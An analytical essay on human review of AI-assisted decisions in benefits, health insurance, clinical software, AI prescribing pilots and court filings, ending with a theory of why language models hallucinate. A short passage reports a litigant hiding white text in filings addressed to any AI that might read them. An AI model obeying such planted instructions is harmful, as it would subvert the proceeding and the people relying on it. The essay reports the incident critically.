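"Commercially reasonable" is an awkward limit for public benefits, because an office that pays them has no commercial interest in getting a claim right. The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) addressed part of this problem. It listed factors for judging whether a review was reasonable, such as the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of reviewing the evidence, and the deployer's capacity and costs. The draft required the deployer to prove that a review was unreasonable, and it presumed that a review was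 reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need.

The word "irreversibly" could exclude many benefits applicants from that presumption, even though it seems designed for them. An office can usually repay a wrongly refused benefit, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The draft applied the presumption to a tenant whose landlord would not renew her lease, so the word does not seem to be meant very strictly.

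The August draft added protections to the statutory definition. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer her decision, and the deployer had to shield her from retaliation. She had to give reasons specific to the evidence, and the deployer had to record the evidence available to her and the timestamps of her review.

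The draft also prohibited the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review, so she could not ask the recommendation software to check its own recommendation. The Act's definition of that technology excludes tools that only summarise, so the wording of the ban would not stop her from using one. She would still have to consider the primary evidence, so she could use a summary to find the employer's letter but not as a substitute for reading it.

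One of the draft's examples fits language models badly. In it, a shop refuses a customer its credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence. That is adequate for checking a number against a cut-off. But a language model can produce a false sentence without any malfunction a technician could find, so a benefits reviewer who checked only that the software was working would miss the error.

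### The Colorado rules and the lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt rules on the notices and the right to review by 1 January 2027. His office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules comments and a public hearing for 26 October. An interim draft of 6 October revised the August text. It is unclear whether Weiser has since adopted final rules.

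Much of the dispute is about how to tell whether software influenced a decision. The August notice offered two standards. Under the stricter one, an output was negligible only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the other, it could be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the October draft's choice of the second standard.

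The October draft kept a presumption from both standards. If the decision-maker saw a recommendation about the person and the decision agreed with it, the law presumes that the recommendation influenced the decision. The deployer can rebut this with evidence of independent review. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also applies when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion on her own grounds.

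A high rate of agreement between a model and a caseworker is poor evidence that the model influenced the caseworker. Suppose the model and a caseworker who never sees its output each make the right choice between granting and refusing in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent. They will still agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of cases. This is a problem for anyone applying the SCHUFA test to an accurate system. Agreement with wrong recommendations is much better evidence of influence. The independent caseworker would agree with only 5% of those, while one who defers to the model would agree with nearly all of them.

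The Chamber would remove the trigger altogether, which goes too far. A rebuttable presumption mainly determines who has to produce evidence, and the office, unlike the applicant, knows what its caseworker read. The caseworker can create that evidence in a few seconds by writing down why the job ended before she sees the recommendation.

Crenshaw also considers the draft's rule on human review more prescriptive than the Act, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the statutory definition also covers primary evidence and bans defaulting to the output. His case is stronger on the independence of reviewers, which the Act does not mention. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

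A court challenge adds to the uncertainty, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. The suit predates SB 26-189 and challenges provisions that the new Act has replaced, so it is unclear how much of the Act a suspension would cover. Weiser's office seems to expect that it will enforce the Act, since it told businesses it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt.

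Enforcement may be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the Act would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. An applicant whose request for review goes unanswered cannot sue under the Act, but she keeps her rights under other laws.

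### California's opt-out and human appeal

California's rules on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they would not help the benefits applicant. *A view from DC* explains that the rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare but, unlike Colorado's Act, they do not cover insurance or public benefits.

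In California, the software must have much more influence before the rules apply. It must substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

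If nobody meets that test, the business must notify people before it uses the software. It must also choose between letting them opt out in favour of another process and letting them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The human appeal is an exception to the opt-out, as is the use of some tools that assess people's ability for admission or hiring.

An opt-out lets a job applicant keep the software out of her case before it makes a mistake. But she has to choose without knowing whether it would have made one, and she may fear that opting out will delay her application. An appeal lets her see the result before deciding whether to ask for a human. Businesses will probably prefer appeals, because few people are likely to appeal and the business does not have to run a second process alongside the software.

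A business can also avoid both by involving a qualified person in every decision. Colorado has no such blanket exclusion, but ZwillGen suggests that a company there might argue that its software does not materially influence the outcome if its reviewers examine every output and its inputs and judge independently. In both states, a person's right to a further human review can therefore depend on the quality of the first one.

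### Three reviewers at the benefits office

The laws use similar words for a real reviewer, and those words are easier to judge against particular people. Suppose the benefits software recommends refusal because of the false resignation. (California's rules would not cover the office, but their definition of involvement is still a useful test.)

A caseworker who has ten seconds for each file can read about 40 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, which may not be enough to finish the recommendation. Even with full authority and all the training, she doesn't meet the Colorado definition, because she can't consider the primary evidence, or the Californian one, because she has no time to analyse anything. The ICO would presumably call her involvement tokenistic. Under SCHUFA, her office would be drawing strongly on the recommendation, because she has no other basis for a decision.

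None of these laws sets a minimum time for human review, and a fixed minimum would be a mistake. Ten seconds might be enough to confirm that an applicant is under 18. To judge whether a review was long enough, an inspector would have to compare the timestamps that Colorado's August draft required with the length of the relevant documents.

Another caseworker has half an hour but can see only the model's summary. Her case is harder to judge because she may think carefully and often disagree with the recommendation. For instance, she could notice that the summary mentions a sick mother and that the benefit rules accept caring duties as a good reason to resign. She exercises real judgement about the recommendation, but she cannot discover that the applicant never resigned, because the employer's letter is not on her screen.

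She does not meet Colorado's definition because she lacks primary evidence. The office might argue that the evidence was not "available" to her, but that argument should fail if the office has the letter in its files and chose not to show it to her. She also fails California's test if the summary is part of the software's output, because she then has no other information to analyse.

The ICO's draft tests, at least as Inside Privacy reports them, are less decisive here. A reviewer could understand the system's logic, limitations and risks and still have no means of checking a sentence it wrote. The final guidance could resolve this by requiring that reviewers have access to the underlying documents. For language models, that access would probably matter more than teaching reviewers how the system works.

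The last caseworker reads the whole file, finds the letter and wants to pay, but she needs her manager's consent to disagree with the software. She therefore has no authority to override under Colorado's wording, or to change the decision under California's. Colorado's August draft would also have counted it against the office if a manager steered her.

The caseworker and the manager, who has the authority, can together make a meaningful reviewer only if the manager also reads the letter and decides on the evidence. Even then, this arrangement misses the files in which the caseworker had doubts but did not want to trouble the manager. Those files are recorded as agreements, so they look the same as files where she found nothing wrong.

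Managers have good reasons to check caseworkers, who can be careless or play favourites. The office could have managers examine a random sample of all decisions, whether or not the caseworker followed the machine's recommendation, so that the check doesn't favour the machine.

These failures have different legal consequences. In the EU, a decision with no real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK and California, the lack of involvement triggers safeguards or appeal rights. In Colorado, the office would struggle to rebut the presumption that the software influenced the decision. In all four places, the organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewer is adequate. If it wrongly decides that she is, it may never tell applicants that they have further rights. The ICO's recruitment study suggests that this mistake is common.

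### Does review on request reach the people who need it?

The main objection to a right of review on request is that it helps only people who know that something went wrong. Even an applicant who sees the false summary may not ask for a review because she is ill, struggles with the language, or fears annoying the office that pays her rent.

A right to human review on request can leave many wrongful refusals uncorrected. Suppose that false summaries lead the office to refuse 200 valid claims a year. If a quarter of those applicants ask for review, and the reviewer corrects every one of their refusals, 150 wrongful refusals still stand. The applicants who ask are also likely to be more confident and better informed, so the right may be least useful to people who rely heavily on the money.

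How many people ask for human review depends partly on what the office tells them. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the Colorado rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that naming a category of data gives a person nothing to investigate. A rejected candidate who learns that an employer considered "employment information" cannot tell what to challenge. If she learns that the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

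This advice is especially useful for catching hallucinations. If the refusal letter falsely states that the applicant left her job voluntarily, she will recognize the error at once, and with more certainty than any caseworker could. Colorado's August draft would have required the main reasons in this kind of detail. But if the summary omits a document or misreports a rule, the letter may look correct to her.

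Timing is another weakness. Under the August draft, the office had 30 days to send the notice and 45 days to complete a review after receiving a request. An applicant who replied immediately could therefore wait 75 days. The draft required the office to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That would protect someone whose existing payments the office wanted to stop, but a new claimant may have no payment to continue.

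The argument for review on request is that it concentrates effort on disputed cases. At 25 minutes a file, reading all 20,000 claims a year takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time caseworkers. An office that does not want to pay for them may give each file ten seconds. Reviewing 500 disputed claims takes about 210 hours, so the office has little excuse for doing it badly. A successful review can also reveal a fault that affects other applicants, although the Colorado provisions on review do not require the office to look for those applicants.

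The objection is therefore right that review on request is not enough on its own, but it does not follow that a human has to read everything. If the office refuses 4,000 of its 20,000 claims a year, one full-time caseworker could read the file before each refusal, which would take about 1,700 hours. Applicants would not have to spot errors themselves, and they could still request review if the caseworker missed one. False statements in an applicant's favour would still get through, and the office might later demand the money back.

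## Duties to check AI output in medicine and in court

Doctors and lawyers often answer personally for their mistakes, whereas a caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal seldom does, because the decision is the office's. The law reserves certain acts to doctors and lawyers, and a court or licensing body can punish them for careless work. Lawmakers and courts rely on this when they require a licensed person to decide, approve or sign what AI has helped to produce. Personal responsibility gives that person a strong reason to check the output, but not the time or documents to do so.

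### Denials of care under SB 1120

Before paying for treatment, a US health insurer often decides whether it is medically necessary, a process known as utilization review. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, software used in this process may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

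California already had rules on which clinicians could deny care. SB 1120 makes clear that software cannot take their place. It also prohibits the software from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients, and requires insurers to review its performance periodically to improve accuracy. State regulators can inspect the software.

West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) describes the law as a ban on denials made solely on the basis of AI, but the text is stricter because it also requires the physician to consider the patient's history. Suppose a model's summary lists a patient as never having tried a cheaper drug, although her record shows she took it for six months. A physician who signs off on the summary without opening the record has not met that requirement.

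Software can apparently still approve care, because the ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, and another provision lets an insurer's staff approve requests. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians. This could be read to include approvals, but the sentence directly follows the ban on adverse decisions and probably concerns only those. Treating approvals more leniently makes sense, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money and the patient's own doctor has already judged the treatment appropriate.

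When an insurer denies care, the law also requires it to explain its clinical reasons and to give the treating provider a written notice with the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number. If the insurer wrongly says that the patient never took a cheaper drug, the treating doctor can call that clinician and correct the mistake. This is a better check on false statements than a general right of appeal because the doctor knows whom to call.

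SB 1120 normally requires a decision within five business days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so such a practice would breach SB 1120 where it applies, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove it.

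The regulator can impose an administrative penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. These penalties fall mainly on the insurer, although the physician signs. Regulators will have to look for violations themselves, because few patients complain. West Hawaii Today cites figures from Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, that 49 million claims were denied in 2021 and fewer than 0.2% of those denials were appealed. The figures cover denials of every kind, so they don't show how often software was at fault.

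Other states passed similar laws in 2025, but their wording differs. Maryland's law resembles California's. Nebraska bars insurers from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for a denial on medical grounds, which could allow a physician's review that adds little. Texas forbids automated systems to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Arizona's wording seems best suited to catching hallucinations because it describes what the reviewer must do. State insurance laws generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so these rules leave many Americans unprotected.

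### When a doctor's ability to check keeps software unregulated

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, partly because the clinician can check its advice. The device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore do not apply to it.

The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
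2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current interpretation. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 23 days earlier. The agency lists it as final, but guidance does not bind companies or courts.

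The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how its developers built and validated it. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or corrupted data. This last recommendation is probably the most useful for a language model. A doctor can learn from a validation study that the model misreports one laboratory result in 200, but she needs the laboratory report to know whether today's potassium figure is wrong.

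Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from her weight, smoking and test results. But it still oversees such software if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

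Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance placed this time limit under the third criterion. The law firm sees no change in the FDA's overall approach and says the agency still has not explained which decisions are "time critical". The new placement is more logical, since lack of time is one reason review fails. But the FDA focuses on the urgency of the medical decision and says little about workload, which can leave a doctor just as short of time.

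The FDA is more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation. Such software could fail the third criterion by directing the doctor's judgement, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. If the tool analyses the scan itself, the FDA will still regulate it as a device.

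The fourth criterion has the same weakness as the EU's exemption for the benefits summariser. Both depend on what the software is intended to let people do, and neither requires proof that they do it. Doctors could accept every recommendation unread, and the software would still not be classed as a device. A defender of the rule would reply that the doctor remains liable for negligent treatment, and that regulating every reference tool as a device would keep useful information from her. That is reasonable for a list of drug interactions, which she can compare with a published source, but less convincing for a fluent summary of a 300-page record, because checking it properly means reading much of the record.

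### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing AI prescribing that gradually phases out doctors' approval. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the software selects a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

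In Utah's pilot of AI-prescribed acne treatments, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Accounts of the second stage differ slightly. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also gives 500 patients for that stage and says the physician reviews their prescriptions daily.

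The company limits the software's possible errors by offering only treatments applied to the skin, excluding severe acne, and serving only adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the software chooses from preapproved treatment plans and cannot compose its own prescriptions. It therefore cannot invent a drug or a dose, as a language model writing freely could, but it can still choose the wrong plan, for example by mistaking another skin condition for acne.

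Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4% during the pilot, about 20 of 500 patients in the second stage would receive a prescription that the physician would have changed. Some of these disagreements would be matters of preference. Daily review is a sensible safeguard because using the wrong cream for a day seldom does lasting harm, but it would be a poor one for a drug that can cause a fatal reaction within an hour.

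The first stage is too small to detect rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistake in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. If they find none in 600, it could still be about 0.5%. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal rarer errors, but only if the cases resemble the patients who sign up.

The weekly sample protects future patients better than current ones. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10%. At that rate, a wrong prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. If the same fault affects 20 patients, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Reviewers would then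 probably discover the fault, but they would have to search the other records to find everyone it affected.

Nolla's patients provide a second check through weekly follow-ups, and those who do not improve go to a clinician. A patient can tell that her skin is no better, but she may not know whether the diagnosis was wrong or the treatment failed. The company also sends the state monthly reports, which KSL says include patient numbers and observed outcomes.

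Once the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance, Nolla is responsible for more of the risk. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The agreement relaxes certain state rules for the pilot but states that this is not an endorsement by Utah. Nolla remains responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

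That permission may be a problem under the FDA's rules for medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA cleared it before the launch. The software does not appear to qualify for the exclusion for clinical decision support, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose and, after the first stage, issues prescriptions without a clinician's prior review. The FDA counts such photographs as medical images even if they were taken for other reasons. Even without the exclusion, Nolla may not have needed clearance, because the FDA applies lighter rules to some devices and chooses not to enforce its rules against others.

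Utah's medical licensing board has already objected to this approach once. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The department replied the next day that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which answered the immediate safety concern but left open what would happen when this review ended. The state involved board members in designing the Nolla pilot.

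### What lawyers must verify

Lawyers in US federal courts had a duty to check their citations long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. A brief that cites an invented case can breach this rule whether a chatbot or a person invented it.

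The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets and enforces its own rules. It says the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a large set. But before filing anything in court, she must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority.

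The benefits office should be careful about copying the contract example, even though the two cases are similar. One false summary in a review of 2,000 contracts may hardly affect the advice to the client. In a benefits office, every summary concerns a different person, so a low average error rate does not help an applicant whose summary is wrong. Her file is closer to a court filing, where the lawyer has to get each citation right.

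Judges give lawyers little room to delegate the checking of AI output. The Habitat Group's *Leasing Attorney Sanctioned for Using Fabricated Evidence Generated by AI* describes a lawyer who asked for forgiveness because he had not known that AI could hallucinate. The court replied that the problem was well known and that he would have discovered it by reading the cases. It relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California decision that requires lawyers to check every citation and forbids them to leave that task to AI or any other technology.

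A lawyer who gives the model genuine cases must still check its output. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a lawyer named Knaak said he had given an AI program published cases he had researched himself and expected it to produce a brief. The resulting memorandum still cited cases that did not exist.

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, which the Divisional Court gave in June 2025 on two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities in a homeless man's claim against Haringey council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work.

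The court listed its powers, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It said that guidance alone was not enough and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. This call may be the most important part of the judgment, because a junior lawyer with an impossible workload cannot change the conditions that lead her to skip the check.

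Some American judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked the output. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed such a certificate in 2023 but dropped the plan in 2024. Critics say these certificates repeat Rule 11. They have a point, since a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with a certificate. A certificate may still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases.

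Since late 2024, Ontario has required lawyers to certify that every authority listed in a factum, the written argument, is authentic. The rule applies whether or not they used AI, which avoids disputes about what counts as AI. But it covers whether a case exists more than what the lawyer says about it. Robeside Assistance's *The SCJ Addresses the Latest in AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes an Ontario factum that correctly cited seven genuine cases but attributed invented quotations to them. The lawyer, who blamed human error, could still have truthfully certified that the seven cases were authentic.

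### JMOR and the uncorrected draft

Finding errors in AI output does not protect a court if the uncorrected version is still submitted. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes the Florida appeal *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*. A lawyer told the court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court.

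If his account is true, he did what most rules on human review require. He knew that the model could be wrong, read the draft critically, recognised the false citations and had the power to remove them. In a test of human oversight, he would have scored 100% for catching them. But the court still received all of them, so as many errors remained as if he had not checked.

Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, calls this a failure of version control. He wants organisations to tie each approval to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can substitute another one unnoticed. A law firm could lock the approved file and let staff submit only that file. The lawyer could also download the filed brief from the court's website and compare it with her approved copy, which would take a few minutes.

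A lawyer who never checked could also give this explanation. A court could test it by asking for the corrected draft and the record of when he saved it. If the draft existed before the filing, he made an administrative mistake, but a draft created after somebody complained would suggest something worse. Either way, the duty to check applies to the document he files, because the judge and the opponent have to work with that version.

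Partial corrections cause a similar problem. Ehrlich (2025) describes a case in which a special master, a person appointed to help the court, could not find two of the cases cited in a brief. The law firm removed those two the same day and refiled the brief with its other false citations still in it. An associate thanked him for catching the two and confirmed that the firm had dealt with the citations. The special master concluded that the lawyers' conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". A reviewer who finds one invented citation has good reason to suspect the rest, and checking only those that someone else has questioned leaves any other false ones in place.

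The benefits office could easily repeat the *JMOR* mistake. Suppose the caseworker reads the employer's letter and changes "she resigned" to "her employer closed" in her notes, but the software that writes decision letters still uses the original summary. An office that measures only whether caseworkers notice errors would count this as a success, but her correction also has to replace the original sentence everywhere the office uses it.

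Hopkins gives two other cases in which reading the document carefully would not have been enough. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid white text on a white background in his filings, most of it addressed to any AI that might read them. It failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. A caseworker who reads a printed letter would not see such text, although her summarising software might process it.

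### Checking a citation and checking a diagnosis

A lawyer can usually find out whether AI output is correct much faster than a doctor can. If she spends one minute searching for each of 30 citations, she will know within half an hour whether all the cases exist. Reading them to find out whether they support her argument takes ten hours at 20 minutes each, which helps to explain why real cases with false quotations get through. Even then, the answer is normally in a published document that both sides can read.

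Some medical facts, such as whether a patient has already taken a drug, are as easy to check as a legal citation. But competent doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs an operation, and the outcome may not show who was right, since a patient who recovers without the operation might have recovered sooner with it. A doctor who disagrees with the software about such a judgement is therefore less certain than a lawyer who searches for a cited case and finds nothing, and may be more willing to defer to it.

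More people check for errors in court than in medicine. The opposing lawyer has a client who benefits if she finds one, the judge can check independently, and the brief usually becomes public. Even so, the false citations in *Nuvola v. Wright* went unnoticed until the court did its own research. Few medical decisions have anyone comparable to an opposing lawyer. Under SB 1120, the treating doctor comes closest because she knows the patient and receives the insurer's reasons for its decision, but she has other patients and might not be paid to dispute it.

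The sanctions differ too. A judge can punish a lawyer for a false citation that harmed nobody, often within weeks and in a public decision that names the lawyer. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor's carelessness injured the patient, which can take years. Licensing boards and insurance regulators can act without such proof, but they first have to learn of the mistake. A doctor who approves a false sentence that does no harm will usually face no consequences.

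The benefits office shares features with both medicine and the courts. Checking the false claim that the applicant resigned is as easy as checking that a court case exists, because the employer's letter is in the file. But the applicant has no professional working for her to challenge the office, and a caseworker who approves the summary seldom faces a personal penalty. Requiring caseworkers to sign summaries, as lawyers sign court filings, would be of little use unless someone checked what they signed.

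### Have sanctions reduced fabricated citations?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It held 979 cases on 1 March 2026, according to Haber, and has grown since. Almost all of these decisions, an average of about 30 a month, came after June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

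Charlotin's database is useful for studying how courts respond to hallucinations, but it cannot measure how often lawyers file them. It contains only hallucinations that somebody noticed and a court discussed in a decision that Charlotin could find. It leaves out false citations that nobody caught, that lawyers withdrew before a ruling, or that appeared in letters and advice that never reached a court. It also does not count filings without hallucinations, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

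The entries also differ greatly in seriousness, though each counts as one case. In one entry in Charlotin, the court ordered a lawyer to take further training over a single false quotation. In another, a man without a lawyer cited six invented cases and misrepresented two more. He lost his appeal, partly because he had repeatedly broken other court rules. Many entries list the use of AI as "implied", meaning that the court or Charlotin inferred it from the nature of the errors.

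A growing total does not prove that sanctions have failed. If the number of briefs drafted with AI triples while fear of punishment halves the share that contain false citations, the number of bad briefs still rises by 50%. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch a larger share of bad briefs than they did in 2023. But lawyers may have become better at removing crude errors while missing the ones that are harder to find, and the database would then understate the problem.

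Another reason to doubt that sanctions have much effect is that they are uneven. A lawyer who expects mild criticism at worst has less reason to spend ten hours reading cases. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* contrasts an appeals court that only criticised a lawyer, despite a dissent calling for sanctions, with a Texas bankruptcy judge who imposed them. Charlotin lists a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 and inform the state bar after admitting that he had not verified his citations. In the patent case described in Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*, the judge initially let the lawyers remove the false citations from their brief but not add anything new, though other consequences remained possible.

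Sanctions also work only on people who know about the risk and can act on it. Professional discipline does not apply to the many people in the database who represent themselves. Even after years of reported cases, some lawyers still say they had never heard of hallucinations. If his account is accurate, the lawyer in *JMOR* had already made the effort that a sanction is supposed to encourage, so a better filing procedure would have helped him more than a larger fine.

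The available evidence shows that sanctions have not stopped fabricated citations, but not whether sanctions have made them rarer. To find out, researchers could check the citations in a random sample of filings from each year, including filings that nobody challenged, and compare courts that punish false citations heavily with courts that do not. They would need to count lawyers' filings separately from those of people representing themselves, and invented cases separately from false quotations.

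Without waiting for that study, courts could run every citation through a legal database when a lawyer submits a brief, and return the brief if a case does not exist. This would take seconds, treat all parties alike and catch invented cases before the judge reads the brief. It would not have flagged the Ontario factum, because all seven cases existed. Lawyers would still have to open each case and check that it contains the words they quote.

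## Why language models state falsehoods and how the rate is measured

The number of errors a lawyer or caseworker has to catch depends partly on how developers train and test the model. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the statistics of that task make it prone to plausible falsehoods. Later training is meant to remove these falsehoods, but many remain because the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) also makes this argument.

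### Judging statements and generating them

A model that generates only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, so generating only true statements is hard when the two are hard to tell apart.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. The main bound is:

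error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's own output is false, V is the number of valid responses, and E is the number of false ones. With many questions, V is the largest number of valid responses to any of them, and E is the smallest number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold 1/E and how often the training text does.

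The proof starts from the fact that twice the misclassification rate equals the share of true statements the classifier rejects plus the share of false ones it accepts. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates these falsehoods at least as often as the classifier accepts them. The share of true statements rejected is the share of training text that falls below the threshold, and a calibrated model generates text from below the threshold about equally often. Valid responses below the threshold have a total probability of at most V/E, since there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest of the low-probability output must be false.

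A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses (V/E) is about 0.5%. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of such responses and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19% of the model's responses will be false.

The bound assumes that all the training text is true. Real training text contains errors, which should lead the model to make more of them. The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would fit the training text better, and training makes that kind of adjustment. Later training can undo the calibration, and the benefits office would use a model that has gone through it. The bound therefore explains where that model's errors come from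 but does not set a minimum for them.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard for a language model to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell and form plurals from millions of examples, but it cannot work out Kalai's birthday from other people's.

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about one in five. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays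 wrong. It gives unfamiliar birthdays as much probability as they have in real text, but it cannot distinguish the right dates from wrong ones.

The exact bound subtracts 2/E, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the singleton rate, where N is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples, perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the last term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful bound for small collections of text.

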